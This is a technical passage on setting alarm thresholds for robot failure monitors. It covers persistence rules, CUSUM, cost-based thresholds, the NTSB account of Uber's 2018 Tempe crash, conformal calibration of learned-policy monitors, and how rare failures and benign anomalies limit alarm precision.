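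A *count rule* is less strict and requires *m* crossings among the last *n* checks. The LandShark monitor used one, which required 21 disagreements in 50 readings. If the rule requires three crossings among any five checks, independent noise sets off an alarm about once in 1,900 hours. That is six times as often as with three in a row, but the monitor can detect a real problem even if the reading briefly dips below the limit.

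Both rules miss short events. A failure that raises the reading for only one check cannot produce three crossings, however large it is, as Gupta and colleagues warned. The rules can also miss slightly longer events. If a failure raises the average reading to 4*σ*, noise still pulls about one reading in six below the limit. If the failure lasts exactly three checks, a single-crossing rule almost always detects it, but the persistence rule detects it only about 60% of the time.

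Waiting for three crossings in a row before raising an alarm delays detection of even a lasting failure. At 10 checks a second, the third crossing comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and in that time an arm moving at 2 m/s travels 40 centimetres.

### Why correlated noise breaks the calculation

The figure of 11,000 hours depends on multiplying *p* by itself, which is correct only when the checks are independent. Noise in robots is often correlated from one check to the next. A patch of rough floor shakes a robot for several seconds, a joint stays stiff until it warms up, and any program that smooths a signal carries part of each reading over into the next.

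Suppose successive readings have a correlation of 0.9, which is roughly what smoothing over one second produces at 10 checks a second. The distribution of each reading is unchanged, so readings are still above 3*σ* at 49 checks an hour on average. But a reading just after a crossing now has a 45% chance of also being above the limit, instead of 1 in 740. The crossings therefore occur in clusters, many of them long enough to satisfy the persistence rule. In the table, each unbroken run of crossings counts as one alarm.

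| Crossings required in a row | False alarms, independent noise | False alarms, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 49 an hour | 27 an hour |
| Two | One in 15 hours | 10 an hour |
| Three | One in 11,000 hours | 5 an hour |

An engineer who assumed independence would expect one false alarm every 15 months but would get five an hour. The persistence rule still removes about four-fifths of the alarms, though the engineer would expect it to remove nearly all of them.

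Checking more often makes this worse because the momentum residual is smoothed. With *K* at 25 per second and 1,000 checks a second, successive residuals have a correlation of about 0.975 even if the input noise is independent from one check to the next. Three crossings in a row then span only two milliseconds and are hardly better evidence than one. It is safer to specify persistence in seconds, make it longer than the noise usually lasts, and measure the false-alarm rate by replaying recorded runs through the complete rule.

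The calculation fails for benign anomalies in the same way. Water that covers a lidar for five seconds produces 50 abnormal checks in a row. A persistence rule would have to require more than 50 to avoid a false alarm, and that would delay every alarm about a lasting fault.

### Separate limits and delay timers

A reading that hovers near its limit can set off the same alarm again and again. Suppose that successive readings are 2.8, 3.1, 2.9, 3.2, 2.7, 3.1 and 1.9, in units of *σ*. With a single limit of 3, the alarm starts three times and stops three times. Engineers can prevent this with *hysteresis*, which means using a higher limit to start the alarm than to stop it:

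- start the alarm if *r* > *t*<sub>on</sub>
- stop it if *r* < *t*<sub>off</sub>, where *t*<sub>off</sub> < *t*<sub>on</sub>
- otherwise leave it as it is

With *t*<sub>on</sub> = 3 and *t*<sub>off</sub> = 2, the same readings produce one alarm instead of three. It starts at the second reading and stops at the last. Hysteresis does not delay detection, but it also cannot prevent the first false alarm, so the operator still has to look at the robot once. The alarm may also stay on long after the problem has gone if the reading settles between the two limits.

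Delay timers use time instead of size to limit alarms. An *on-delay* sounds the alarm only after the reading has stayed above the limit for a set period, so it is a persistence rule measured in seconds and misses the same short events. An *off-delay* keeps the alarm active for a set period after the reading falls back below the limit. This merges a burst of crossings into one alarm, but a second, unrelated failure during that period may not trigger a new sound.

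### Adding up small deviations

A persistence rule ignores how far each reading exceeds the limit, and it discards every reading below the limit. A worn joint that always needs slightly too much torque might therefore never set off an alarm. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, is designed to detect small, lasting deviations.

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, explain how to tune one. They predict each measurement with a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines a model of the system with its past measurements, and then convert the residuals of all the sensors into one score:

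*z<sub>k</sub>* = *r<sub>k</sub>*<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> *r<sub>k</sub>*

Here *r<sub>k</sub>* is the list of residuals at check *k*, and Σ is a matrix that describes how much they normally vary and how they vary together. With a single sensor, *z* is just the square of the residual measured in standard deviations, so a residual of 3*σ* scores 9. A conventional *chi-squared* detector raises an alarm whenever *z* exceeds a fixed limit. The CUSUM instead keeps a running total:

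*S<sub>k</sub>* = max(0, *S*<sub>*k*−1</sub> + *z<sub>k</sub>* − *b*)

The detector raises an alarm when the running total *S* exceeds a threshold *h*, then resets *S* to zero. It subtracts the bias *b* at every check so that ordinary noise does not accumulate. In a healthy system the average of *z* equals the number of measurements, *m*, so *b* has to be larger than *m*. If *b* is smaller, *S* drifts upwards until it causes a false alarm, however high the threshold. If *b* is much too large, it also cancels the effect of real faults.

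Murguia and Ruths choose *h* from the false-alarm rate that the operator is willing to accept. They define this rate as one divided by the average number of checks between alarms in a healthy system. No exact formula gives that average for a CUSUM, so they divide the range from 0 to *h* into many small intervals, calculate the probability of moving from each interval to every other at the next check, and use these probabilities to estimate how many checks the total takes on average to pass *h*. They then adjust *h* until the resulting rate matches the chosen one.

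Suppose an operator will accept one false alarm per eight-hour shift from one sensor checked 10 times a second, or one in 288,000 checks. A chi-squared detector needs a limit on *z* of about 21.5, so that only residuals beyond 4.64*σ* in either direction set it off. For the same false alarm rate, a CUSUM with *b* = 2 needs a threshold *h* of about 25.

If a fault shifts the residual by a constant 2*σ*, the average of *z* rises from 1 to 5, so the CUSUM gains about 3 at each check and passes 25 after roughly one second. The chi-squared detector triggers only when noise adds another 2.64*σ*, which takes 24 seconds on average. The CUSUM is slightly worse at detecting very short events, because a single abnormal reading needs a *z* of about 27 to trigger it from zero, compared with 21.5 for the chi-squared detector.

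These figures hold only if the model is correct and the noise is Gaussian. The residuals of a Kalman filter are then independent from one check to the next, so correlated noise is not a problem. If the model is wrong, the residuals become correlated again, and the effect is worse because the CUSUM is designed to accumulate the small, lasting errors that a wrong model produces. Murguia and Ruths also count an alarm as false only if there is no fault or attack. They would count an alarm caused by a slipping wheel as correct even if the robot reaches its destination, so an operator may receive useless alarms at a much higher rate than the one chosen.

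### Limits that follow the task

A fixed limit has to allow for the noisiest part of a robot's work. If the torque error of an arm has a standard deviation of 0.5 Nm in slow movements and 2 Nm in fast ones, a 3*σ* limit that suits both must be 6 Nm. A contact that adds 4 Nm during a slow movement then goes unnoticed, although it is eight times the usual error. An adaptive limit avoids this by depending on the context *c*:

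alarm if |*r* − mean(*c*)| > *k* × *σ*(*c*)

With *k* = 3, the limit would be 1.5 Nm in slow movements and 6 Nm in fast ones.

For repetitive work, the context can be how far the task has progressed. Haddadin and colleagues describe an industrial method called the *torque tube*. The program records the motor torque at each moment while the robot performs a movement one or more times. It then adds a margin to the recording to set the band of torques permitted when the robot repeats the movement. The method needs no model of the arm, and because the recording includes the usual friction, friction that stays the same causes no alarms.

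Each recording is valid for only one movement, so engineers must record it again after changing the path or the controller, and the method cannot be used when the robot plans its path as it goes. The recordings also take up a lot of memory. Because the band is tied to time, a harmless pause could put every later torque outside it unless the program tracks the robot's real progress.

A monitor with adaptive limits depends on knowing the context. If the speed sensor wrongly reports a fast movement, the arm in the example above tolerates a 6 Nm push when it should tolerate only 1.5 Nm. Limits that keep adapting during operation can also adapt to damage. A failing bearing raises the motor current a little every week, and if the program treats each week's readings as the new normal, the limit rises too.

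### The cheapest threshold

None of these rules determines how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid a missed failure. In principle, an engineer can calculate this from the costs. Let *π* be the share of checks at which a failure is present or coming, *C*<sub>M</sub> the cost of a missed failure, and *C*<sub>F</sub> the cost of a false alarm. If the monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds *t*, the expected cost per check is

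*C*(*t*) = *π* *C*<sub>M</sub> *F*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + (1 − *π*) *C*<sub>F</sub> [1 − *F*<sub>0</sub>(*t*)]

where *F*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) is the probability that the score stays at or below *t* when there is a failure, and *F*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is the same probability when there is none. Raising *t* slightly adds some missed failures and removes some false alarms. The cost is lowest where the two effects balance. Setting the derivative to zero gives

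*f*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) / *f*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) = (1 − *π*) *C*<sub>F</sub> / (*π* *C*<sub>M</sub>)

where *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>0</sub> are the probability densities of the score with and without a failure. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm when the score is so much more typical of failures than of normal operation that it outweighs both the rarity of failures and the cost of a false alarm. This assumes that higher scores always make a failure more likely.

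If both densities are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and a failure raises the average score from 0 to *μ*, the cheapest threshold is

*t*\* = *μ*/2 + (1/*μ*) ln[(1 − *π*) *C*<sub>F</sub> / (*π* *C*<sub>M</sub>)]

The table applies this formula to invented cases with *μ* = 4.

| Checks with a failure | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest threshold | Failures missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
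| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.58 | 8% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 3.73 | 39% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 3.73 | 39% | 6% |

In the first case, about five in six alarms are false even though the threshold is the best one possible. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that the threshold was set badly. When a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, several false alarms are worth accepting for each failure detected. In the last row, failures are a hundred times rarer, so the best threshold is higher and misses far more of them, yet 94% of the alarms are still false.

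Designers of alerting systems tend to prefer false alarms to misses. They have generally chosen low thresholds, which produce many more false alerts than missed events, according to earlier work cited by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. The formula supports this choice when misses do enough harm, but designers seldom have the numbers it requires.

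The failure rate is hard to measure because a robot good enough to use rarely fails. A team that observes no failures in 1,000 runs cannot tell whether the true rate is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 200,000. The rate also changes when the robot moves to a new site. The density *f*<sub>1</sub> is even harder to estimate, since it describes the monitor's scores during failures that may not have happened yet. Partly for this reason, Murguia and Ruths avoid methods that require *f*<sub>1</sub> and tune their detectors on healthy behaviour alone. This lets them choose the false-alarm rate, but not the rate of missed failures.

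The costs are also hard to estimate, because one threshold often has to cover missed failures as different as a dropped screw and a pedestrian's death. The formula treats the cost of a false alarm as constant, but in simulated flights run by Wickens and colleagues, busy pilots whose alerts were often false took longer to respond to real system failures. This suggests that each false alarm makes later failures more harmful, and that *C*<sub>F</sub> therefore depends on the threshold it is used to set.

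### The one-second delay in Uber's test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a delay that Uber had built into the car because of false alarms.

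The car's program classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. In an emergency, it first suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told the investigators that it feared false alarms, in which the car would make an extreme manoeuvre to avoid a danger that did not exist. The concern was legitimate, since needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash.

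The one-second suppression was in effect an on-delay, during which the operator was the safeguard. However, the car did not alert her when the delay began, and she was expected to notice the danger herself.

Once the second was over, the car would brake up to the program's limits if that could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

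The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The program then classified her alternately as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary or as moving along the next lane. As a result, it never combined the several seconds of evidence that she was crossing the road. A CUSUM would fail in much the same way if its total were repeatedly reset to zero.

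| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | The radar detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | The program plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | The program predicts a bicycle in the car's path, and the one-second suppression begins |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | The suppression ends, the alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
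| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car covered about 19 metres during the suppressed second, but the NTSB's account does not support the conclusion that the delay killed the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the program could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits. Those limits allowed deceleration to grow by only 5 m/s² each second, so even immediate braking would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph before impact. Without the delay, the rule against braking merely to soften a collision would still have applied. The delay did give the operator one second less warning, because the alert sounded only when the suppression ended.

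The NTSB found that a design that ruled out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing automated cars on public roads. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the known limitations of its system, and had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The one-second suppression does not appear in the report's listed findings.

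The NTSB judged the probable cause of the crash to be the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She had been streaming a television programme and looked up only about one second before the impact. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its poor oversight of operators, its lack of measures to keep them attentive, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

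Uber relied on the operator to act during the one-second delay when the car would not brake, but it seldom checked whether its operators were paying attention. After the crash, it put a second person back in each car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and changed the program so that the car brakes as hard as its limits allow, even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision.

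## What a calibrated false-alarm rate guarantees

Murguia and Ruths could choose a false-alarm rate in advance because they assumed a correct model and Gaussian noise. Neither assumption suits a robot that runs a learned policy, because its anomaly scores usually come from a neural network and follow no known distribution. Conformal calibration works with any score, whatever its distribution, because it uses only the order of the scores from past successful runs.

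FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues published in 2025, applied this method to learned policies. It learns from successful runs what the robot's observations usually look like and gives less likely ones a higher score. It sets its threshold from successful runs too, so it needs no examples of failure. Several later studies used its main score, logpZO, for comparison, so readers can compare how the same score behaves after calibration on different robots.

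### Ranking successful runs

The basic method has four steps:

1. Run the robot in the conditions where it will work, and keep *n* successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. For each run *j*, record the highest anomaly score it reached, *s<sub>j</sub>*.
3. Sort these maxima from lowest to highest.
4. Choose *α*, the acceptable share of successful runs with a false alarm, and use the maximum at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.

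The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds the threshold.

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) calibrated monitors for a surgical research robot with 19 successful runs per task and *α* = 0.05. Since (19 + 1) × 0.95 = 19, their threshold was the highest of the 19 runs' maximum scores.

If a new successful run and the original 19 all took place under the same conditions, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest maximum. The new run sets off an alarm only if its maximum is the highest, so the probability of a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5%. With *α* = 0.10, the threshold would be the 18th-lowest of the 19 maxima, and the new run would set off an alarm if its maximum ranked among the top two of the 20.

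Nineteen is also the smallest number of successful runs that can support a 5% bound. With 18, the threshold given by the formula would be the 19th of 18 maxima, which does not exist. A 1% bound requires at least 99 successful runs, and a 0.1% bound requires at least 999.

The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new run, and leaving it out can matter a great deal when there are few runs. With 20 runs, an engineer who took the 95th percentile would choose the 19th-smallest maximum, which a new run would exceed with a probability of 2 in 21, or 9.5%. With the formula, the engineer would choose the largest maximum, and the probability would be 4.8%.

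Reducing each run to one number also avoids the problem of correlated noise. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* that readings within a run can depend on one another as long as the runs are interchangeable.

### A threshold that changes during the task

A single threshold has to be above the highest scores from normal work, even if those occur only while the robot grasps something. FAIL-Detect and several later monitors therefore use a threshold that changes during the run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the full calculation.

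They first extend shorter runs to a common length by repeating the final score, then split the successful runs into two groups. The first group, 30% of the runs, supplies the average score *μ<sub>t</sub>* at each moment *t* and a spread *σ<sub>t</sub>*. The spread is the largest distance from the average at that moment, after the program has set aside the most unusual runs. For each run in the second group, the program finds the largest deviation relative to the spread:

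*D<sub>j</sub>* = max over *t* of (*s<sub>j,t</sub>* − *μ<sub>t</sub>*) / *σ<sub>t</sub>*

It then ranks these values and sets *h* to the one that a share 1 − *α* of them fall below. The threshold at each moment is *μ<sub>t</sub>* + *hσ<sub>t</sub>*. Because *D<sub>j</sub>* is again one number per run, the same ranking argument applies, as long as the program includes the "+ 1".

Suppose *h* is 1.5. While the arm approaches a cup, the average score is 0.1 and the spread is 0.05, so the threshold is 0.175. During the grasp, the average is 0.4 and the spread is 0.2, so the threshold rises to 0.7. A score of 0.5 sets off an alarm during the approach but not during the grasp.

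The changing threshold needs more data. If only 70% of the runs go into the second group, a 5% bound takes about 28 successful runs instead of 19. The changing threshold also does not always detect more failures. On the surgical robot, Huang and colleagues found that their best monitor detected 95.6% of failures with a constant threshold and 87.5% with a changing one, while its false-alarm rate fell from 2.5% to zero.

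### The exact guarantee

For a threshold *λ* set in this way and a new successful run with scores *r<sub>t</sub>*, the guarantee is

P(max over *t* of *r<sub>t</sub>* > *λ*) ≤ *α*

The guarantee holds if the new run and the calibration runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. In practice, this requires the same robot, task, surroundings and policy. Each term of the guarantee limits what an operator can expect from it.

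The probability is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, but they collect only one, and it may be unrepresentative. If the threshold is the highest of 19 maxima, and the runs are independent, the chance that the monitor's true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% is 0.9<sup>19</sup>, or about 13.5%. Roughly one team in seven would install a monitor with at least twice its planned false-alarm rate of 5%. With 999 calibration runs, the true rate would almost always lie between 3% and 7%.

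The guarantee also limits the share of successful runs with a false alarm, not the number of alarms per run or per hour. Under a 5% bound, a robot that completes 200 successful runs a day could interrupt its operator ten times a day, or more if some runs set off several alarms. The bounds of separate monitors also add up. Huang and colleagues calibrated one monitor for a fixed camera and another for a camera on the robot's wrist, so false alarms from either could reach 10% of successful runs, although in their tests the figure was 2.5%.

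If engineers pool several tasks, the bound applies to the pool as a whole, not to each task. Across ten equally common tasks, one could set off alarms in half of its successful runs and the other nine in none, and the average false-alarm rate would still be 5%.

Unlike Murguia and Ruths's rate, this bound covers benign anomalies, because a run with a fly on the table is still a successful run, but it covers them only at the rate at which they occurred during calibration. Suppose a harmless disturbance affects 2% of successful runs. There is a 68% chance that none of the 19 calibration runs contains it. The threshold then reflects only undisturbed runs, and the monitor may flag the disturbance every time, which still fits within the 5% bound. If it does, and the same robot moves to a workshop where the disturbance affects 30% of successful runs, at least 30% of its successful runs will set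 off a false alarm.

Disturbances that appear in many calibration runs cause the opposite problem: they raise the threshold, so the monitor misses failures with moderate scores. The guarantee doesn't limit how many failures are missed, because the calibration uses no failed runs. A monitor that ignored the robot and raised an alarm in a random 5% of runs would meet a 5% false-alarm guarantee.

### Same false-alarm promise, very different monitors

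The surgical study shows that the promised false-alarm rate is a poor guide to how many failures a monitor misses. Huang and colleagues tested four tasks: picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and pulling back tissue and inserting a tube on a real robot. They kept a further 20 successful runs per task, 80 in total, and collected 320 failed runs. Most of their scores came from a world model, a network that learns from successful demonstrations how the camera view should change when the robot moves. The table gives results for five combinations of score and camera, all calibrated with the same 19 runs per task and a promised false-alarm rate of 5%.

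| Score | Camera | False alarms | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| How untypical the new view is | Wrist | 2.5% | 95.6% |
| How untypical the new view is | Fixed | 0% | 46.2% |
| logpZO | Wrist | 2.5% | 61.9% |
| Error of the world model's prediction | Wrist | 7.5% | 19.7% |
| Uncertainty of the world model | Fixed | 1.2% | 1.6% |

Huang and colleagues calibrated 14 combinations with a constant threshold, and 13 stayed within the promised 5% false-alarm rate. The exception reached 7.5%, which is unsurprising with so few runs. The best monitor's two false alarms both came from the ring task, where they amount to 10% of the 20 successes, but a true rate of 5% would produce two or more about a quarter of the time. When the researchers retrained that monitor from four different random starting points, its false-alarm rate was worse on average, at 4.7% with a standard deviation of 4.1 points.

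With changing thresholds, 3 of the 14 exceeded 5%. One of these, which measured how varied the policy's proposed movements were, reached 17.5%. A vision-language model that judged the videos without calibration raised false alarms in 12.5% of successes when using the fixed camera and 16.2% when using the wrist camera.

Ward and colleagues worked with a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. A technician steered it from more than 7,000 miles away, so their results are about the monitor, not a learned policy. They had 14 successful runs and 9 failed ones. They randomly split the successful runs in half 32 times, each time using one half for calibration and the other for testing. They set the guaranteed false-alarm rate at 15%.

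Their best monitor, which used the uncertainty of a world model, flagged 12.1% of successes and 95.1% of failures. Huang and colleagues' adaptation of that score detected at most 5.6% of failures, whether its calibrated threshold was constant or changing. A score can therefore meet its false-alarm guarantee on two robots but detect most failures on one and very few on the other. The logpZO score also met the guarantee on the cable task, with a false-alarm rate of 13.2%.

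Other scores exceeded the guaranteed false-alarm rate. A measure of how smoothly the robot moved flagged 35% of successes, and random numbers, which Ward and colleagues included as a control, flagged 45%. They suspect that with so few runs, the calibration half sometimes differed by chance from the other half. That can happen in a single split, but such differences should largely cancel out over many. With seven calibration runs, the formula sets the threshold at the highest of the runs' maximum scores, and over all random splits exactly one success in eight (12.5%) would exceed it, whatever the score. A plain 85% quantile without the "+ 1" could set the threshold at the second-highest maximum instead and allow 25%. That may account for part of the excess, and chance may account for some of it with only 32 splits, but changed conditions cannot be the cause when the halves are random.

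A measured false-alarm rate can also seem not to match *α* because it counts time steps instead of runs. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) report on six tasks with ten random seeds each. An *α* of 0.05 flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal time steps, and an *α* of 0.99 flagged only 10 to 15%. They conclude that the nominal level does not match the results. However, *α* limits the share of successful runs with at least one alarm, and a run can contain an alarm even when nearly all its steps are unflagged. An *α* of 0.99 permits an alarm in almost every successful run, so the per-step figures don't show whether the bound holds. Rolland and colleagues also leave out the "+ 1", so they call their level approximate.

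They calibrated on human demonstrations, but the guarantee applies to the robot's successful runs. Huang and colleagues compared the two on their own robot and found that its successful runs had median scores 2 to 8% lower than the demonstrations, with less spread. A threshold set from demonstrations would probably have been too high for that robot, causing fewer false alarms but more missed failures.

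### Unseen tasks and altered scenes

A general-purpose robot will receive instructions for which nobody has collected calibration runs. Park, Li and colleagues studied this case with vision-language-action models, which are instruction-following policies such as π0. They calibrated on successful runs from some tasks and tested on others, and they acknowledge that exchangeability then holds only approximately.

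Their monitor reads the policy's internal signals. Training it requires both failed and successful runs, though the threshold still comes from successes alone. Instead of false-alarm rates, they report two kinds of accuracy, one that weights successes and failures equally and one that weights them by how often they occur. Together, these imply a rough false-alarm rate for each monitor. The estimates below are for π0 on ten simulated household tasks, and assume that its success rate on unseen tasks was about the same as its overall rate of 84%. The published accuracies are averages over *α* = 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, so the promised false-alarm rate was 20% on average.

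| Monitor | False alarms, seen tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from known examples (Mahalanobis) | About 14% | About 55% |
| logpZO | About 14% | About 32% |
| Hide-and-Seek | About 6% | About 7% |

All three monitors appear to have stayed within the guaranteed false-alarm rate on familiar tasks, but two of them exceeded it on new ones. This pattern holds for any true success rate from 70 to 90%, although the underlying accuracies varied considerably between the three random splits of the tasks. Park, Li and colleagues explain their own monitor's stability by showing that its scores during successful runs look much the same on seen and unseen tasks. They observed this on only ten tasks, so it may not hold on others.

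The same difficulty arises when a robot does a familiar task in an altered scene. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) tested monitors in simulations with changed lighting, backgrounds, camera positions and object layouts, and on a real robot with fruit or a pan added to the scene. They set thresholds from 20 successful runs per task, or 10 on the real robot. The policy still succeeded in many runs in the altered scenes.

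Römer and colleagues' own score measures how much two copies of the policy, trained on the same data in a different order, disagree about what to do. It raised a false alarm in 19% of successful runs, compared with 42% for logpZO and 46% for another detector of unfamiliar images. Calibration with the same *α* should have kept all three rates below the same limit. Unless Römer and colleagues chose an *α* that allowed false alarms in nearly half of successful runs, the guarantee no longer held for at least the two image-based scores. The scenes in these runs had been altered, and operators most need the guarantee in such conditions, because an altered scene is a benign anomaly whenever the policy copes with it.

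Slower changes have the same effect. Ward and colleagues write that the guaranteed rate may not hold in use because hardware wears, sensors drift, surroundings change and operators behave differently. Run length also matters, because a longer run gives the score more chances to reach a high maximum. Their runs lasted between 18 seconds and 3 minutes. If a robot's jobs become longer on average, its false alarms per run will tend to increase even if the robot has not changed.

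### Recalibration and adaptive calibration

Ward and colleagues recommend that long-term deployments either refit the thresholds or adapt them continuously. Refitting restores the guarantee for the new conditions, but somebody has to notice that conditions have changed, collect new successful runs and confirm that they succeeded. The number of attempts this takes depends on the policy. The policy in Huang and colleagues' needle task succeeded in only 10 of 20 undisturbed runs, so 19 successes would take about 38 attempts. Until the new set is complete, the operator works with a threshold that has no guaranteed false-alarm rate. If conditions change every day, they may never last long enough to complete a set, particularly if the operator wants a 1% bound, which requires 99 successes.

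Adaptive calibration adjusts the threshold after every successful run. One simple rule is

*λ*<sub>new</sub> = *λ* + *γ*(*e* − *α*)

where *e* is 1 if the run set off a false alarm and 0 if it did not, and *γ* is a step size that the engineer chooses. With *α* = 0.05, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.95*γ*, and each quiet success lowers it by 0.05*γ*. The threshold therefore stays level when there is one false alarm for every 19 quiet successes. If the scores have an upper and a lower limit, the threshold cannot drift away for ever: above the highest possible score no alarms occur and it must fall, and below the lowest every run sets one off and it must rise. Over a long enough period, the share of false alarms therefore approaches *α*, even if the runs are not exchangeable.

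The guarantee applies over the long run, and the operator still receives the false alarms that the rule uses to raise the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, and a new workshop raises the usual maximum from below 10 to about 12. If *γ* is 0.5, it takes at least five false alarms for the threshold to catch up. A larger step would reduce that number, but each false alarm would then make the monitor much less sensitive to failures for some time.

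The rule also requires the true outcome of every run, which can be hard to obtain. If the robot stops whenever the alarm sounds, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded, so the program cannot classify the alarm as true or false. If the robot reports its own success, the report may be wrong, as it was in nearly half of the cube transfers that Bedi examined. Each time the monitor correctly flags a failure that the robot reports as a success, the program records a false alarm and raises the threshold, which makes the monitor less likely to flag the next such failure.

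## Why a better anomaly detector does not remove benign anomalies

Recalibration changes the threshold but not the score. An operator who still gets too many false alarms may ask for a better detector, and Gupta and colleagues saw few other ways to eliminate these alarms.

Whether a better detector reduces false alarms depends on what causes them. Failures may be so rare that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones. The detector may flag anomalies when the operator cares only about failures. Or a harmless event may produce the same readings as the start of a failure. These problems often occur together but have different remedies.

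### Rare failures

Suppose a share *π* of a robot's runs fail, and let *Se* and *Sp* be the monitor's sensitivity and specificity with failures as the target. Out of *N* runs, *πN* fail, and the monitor flags *Se* × *πN* of them. The other (1 − *π*)*N* runs do not fail, and it flags a share 1 − *Sp* of those. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives Bayes' rule:

precision = *Se* *π* / [*Se* *π* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *π*)]

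If one run in 1,000 fails, a monitor with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a precision of about 9%. In 1,000 runs, it raises roughly one true alarm and ten false ones. Perfect sensitivity would barely improve the precision, because there is only one failure to find. Increasing the specificity from 99% to 99.9% would raise the precision to 49%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this rule to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare an event is when judging a warning of it. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

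Axelsson then imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions. He assumed each intrusion affects ten records, so he treated each group of ten as one event, giving 100,000 events a day. If the detector catches both intrusions and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, the security officer gets two true alarms and one false one, a precision of about 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision is still 58%. But if it catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day, and precision falls to 2%.

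He concluded that such a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. He acknowledges that he assumed the numbers of intrusions and records, but the conclusion holds for any rare event.

Robot monitors can look much better in tests than they would in use, because researchers test them with a far higher share of anomalies than a working robot encounters. *RAPT* (2026) describes a monitor for a humanoid robot that flagged 56 of 63 anomalous runs and 1 of 15 nominal ones, so 56 of its 57 alarms were correct. If only one run in 100 were anomalous, about 12% of its alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

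Even the 12% is very uncertain. One false alarm in 15 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 32%, so the 12% could really be anywhere between 3% and 84%. The one false alarm also came from a ten-minute run that the researchers had deliberately made difficult. To predict how many false alarms a monitor will cause in use, a test needs many more nominal runs than anomalous ones, but this test had more anomalous runs than nominal ones.

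Because failures are rare, the absence of an alarm also seems more informative than it is. If one run in 1,000 fails, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right about 99.9% of the time. Axelsson found the same effect in intrusion detection, where the absence of an alarm was almost always correct whatever the detection rate. Overall accuracy is therefore nearly useless for evaluating a failure monitor.

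### A perfect detector with the wrong target

The calculation above used specificity to failures. Most anomaly detectors are designed to separate anomalies from nominal runs, and improving them at that task does not necessarily improve their specificity to failures.

A hypothetical fleet of robots performs 10,000 runs a day. Ten runs fail, each with a visible anomaly. Another 500 contain a benign anomaly, and the remaining 9,490 are nominal. The table shows the alarms that four detectors would raise.

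| Detector | Alarms on failures | Alarms on benign anomalies | Alarms on nominal runs | Total alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 95% of all anomalies and 1% of nominal runs | 9.5 | 475 | 95 | 579 | 1.6% |
| Flags 95% of all anomalies and no nominal runs | 9.5 | 475 | 0 | 485 | 2.0% |
| Flags every anomaly and no nominal runs | 10 | 500 | 0 | 510 | 2.0% |
| Flags 90% of failures, 10% of benign anomalies and 1% of nominal runs | 9 | 50 | 95 | 154 | 5.8% |

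Replacing the detector in the top row with a perfect anomaly detector removes 95 alarms caused by noise but adds 25 for benign anomalies that the original detector missed. The total number of alarms operators receive each day falls by only 12%, and 98% of the remaining alarms are still false.

The reason is easiest to see as a ceiling. If a detector flags the same share of harmful and benign anomalies, then however good it is,

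precision ≤ anomalies that lead to failure / all anomalies

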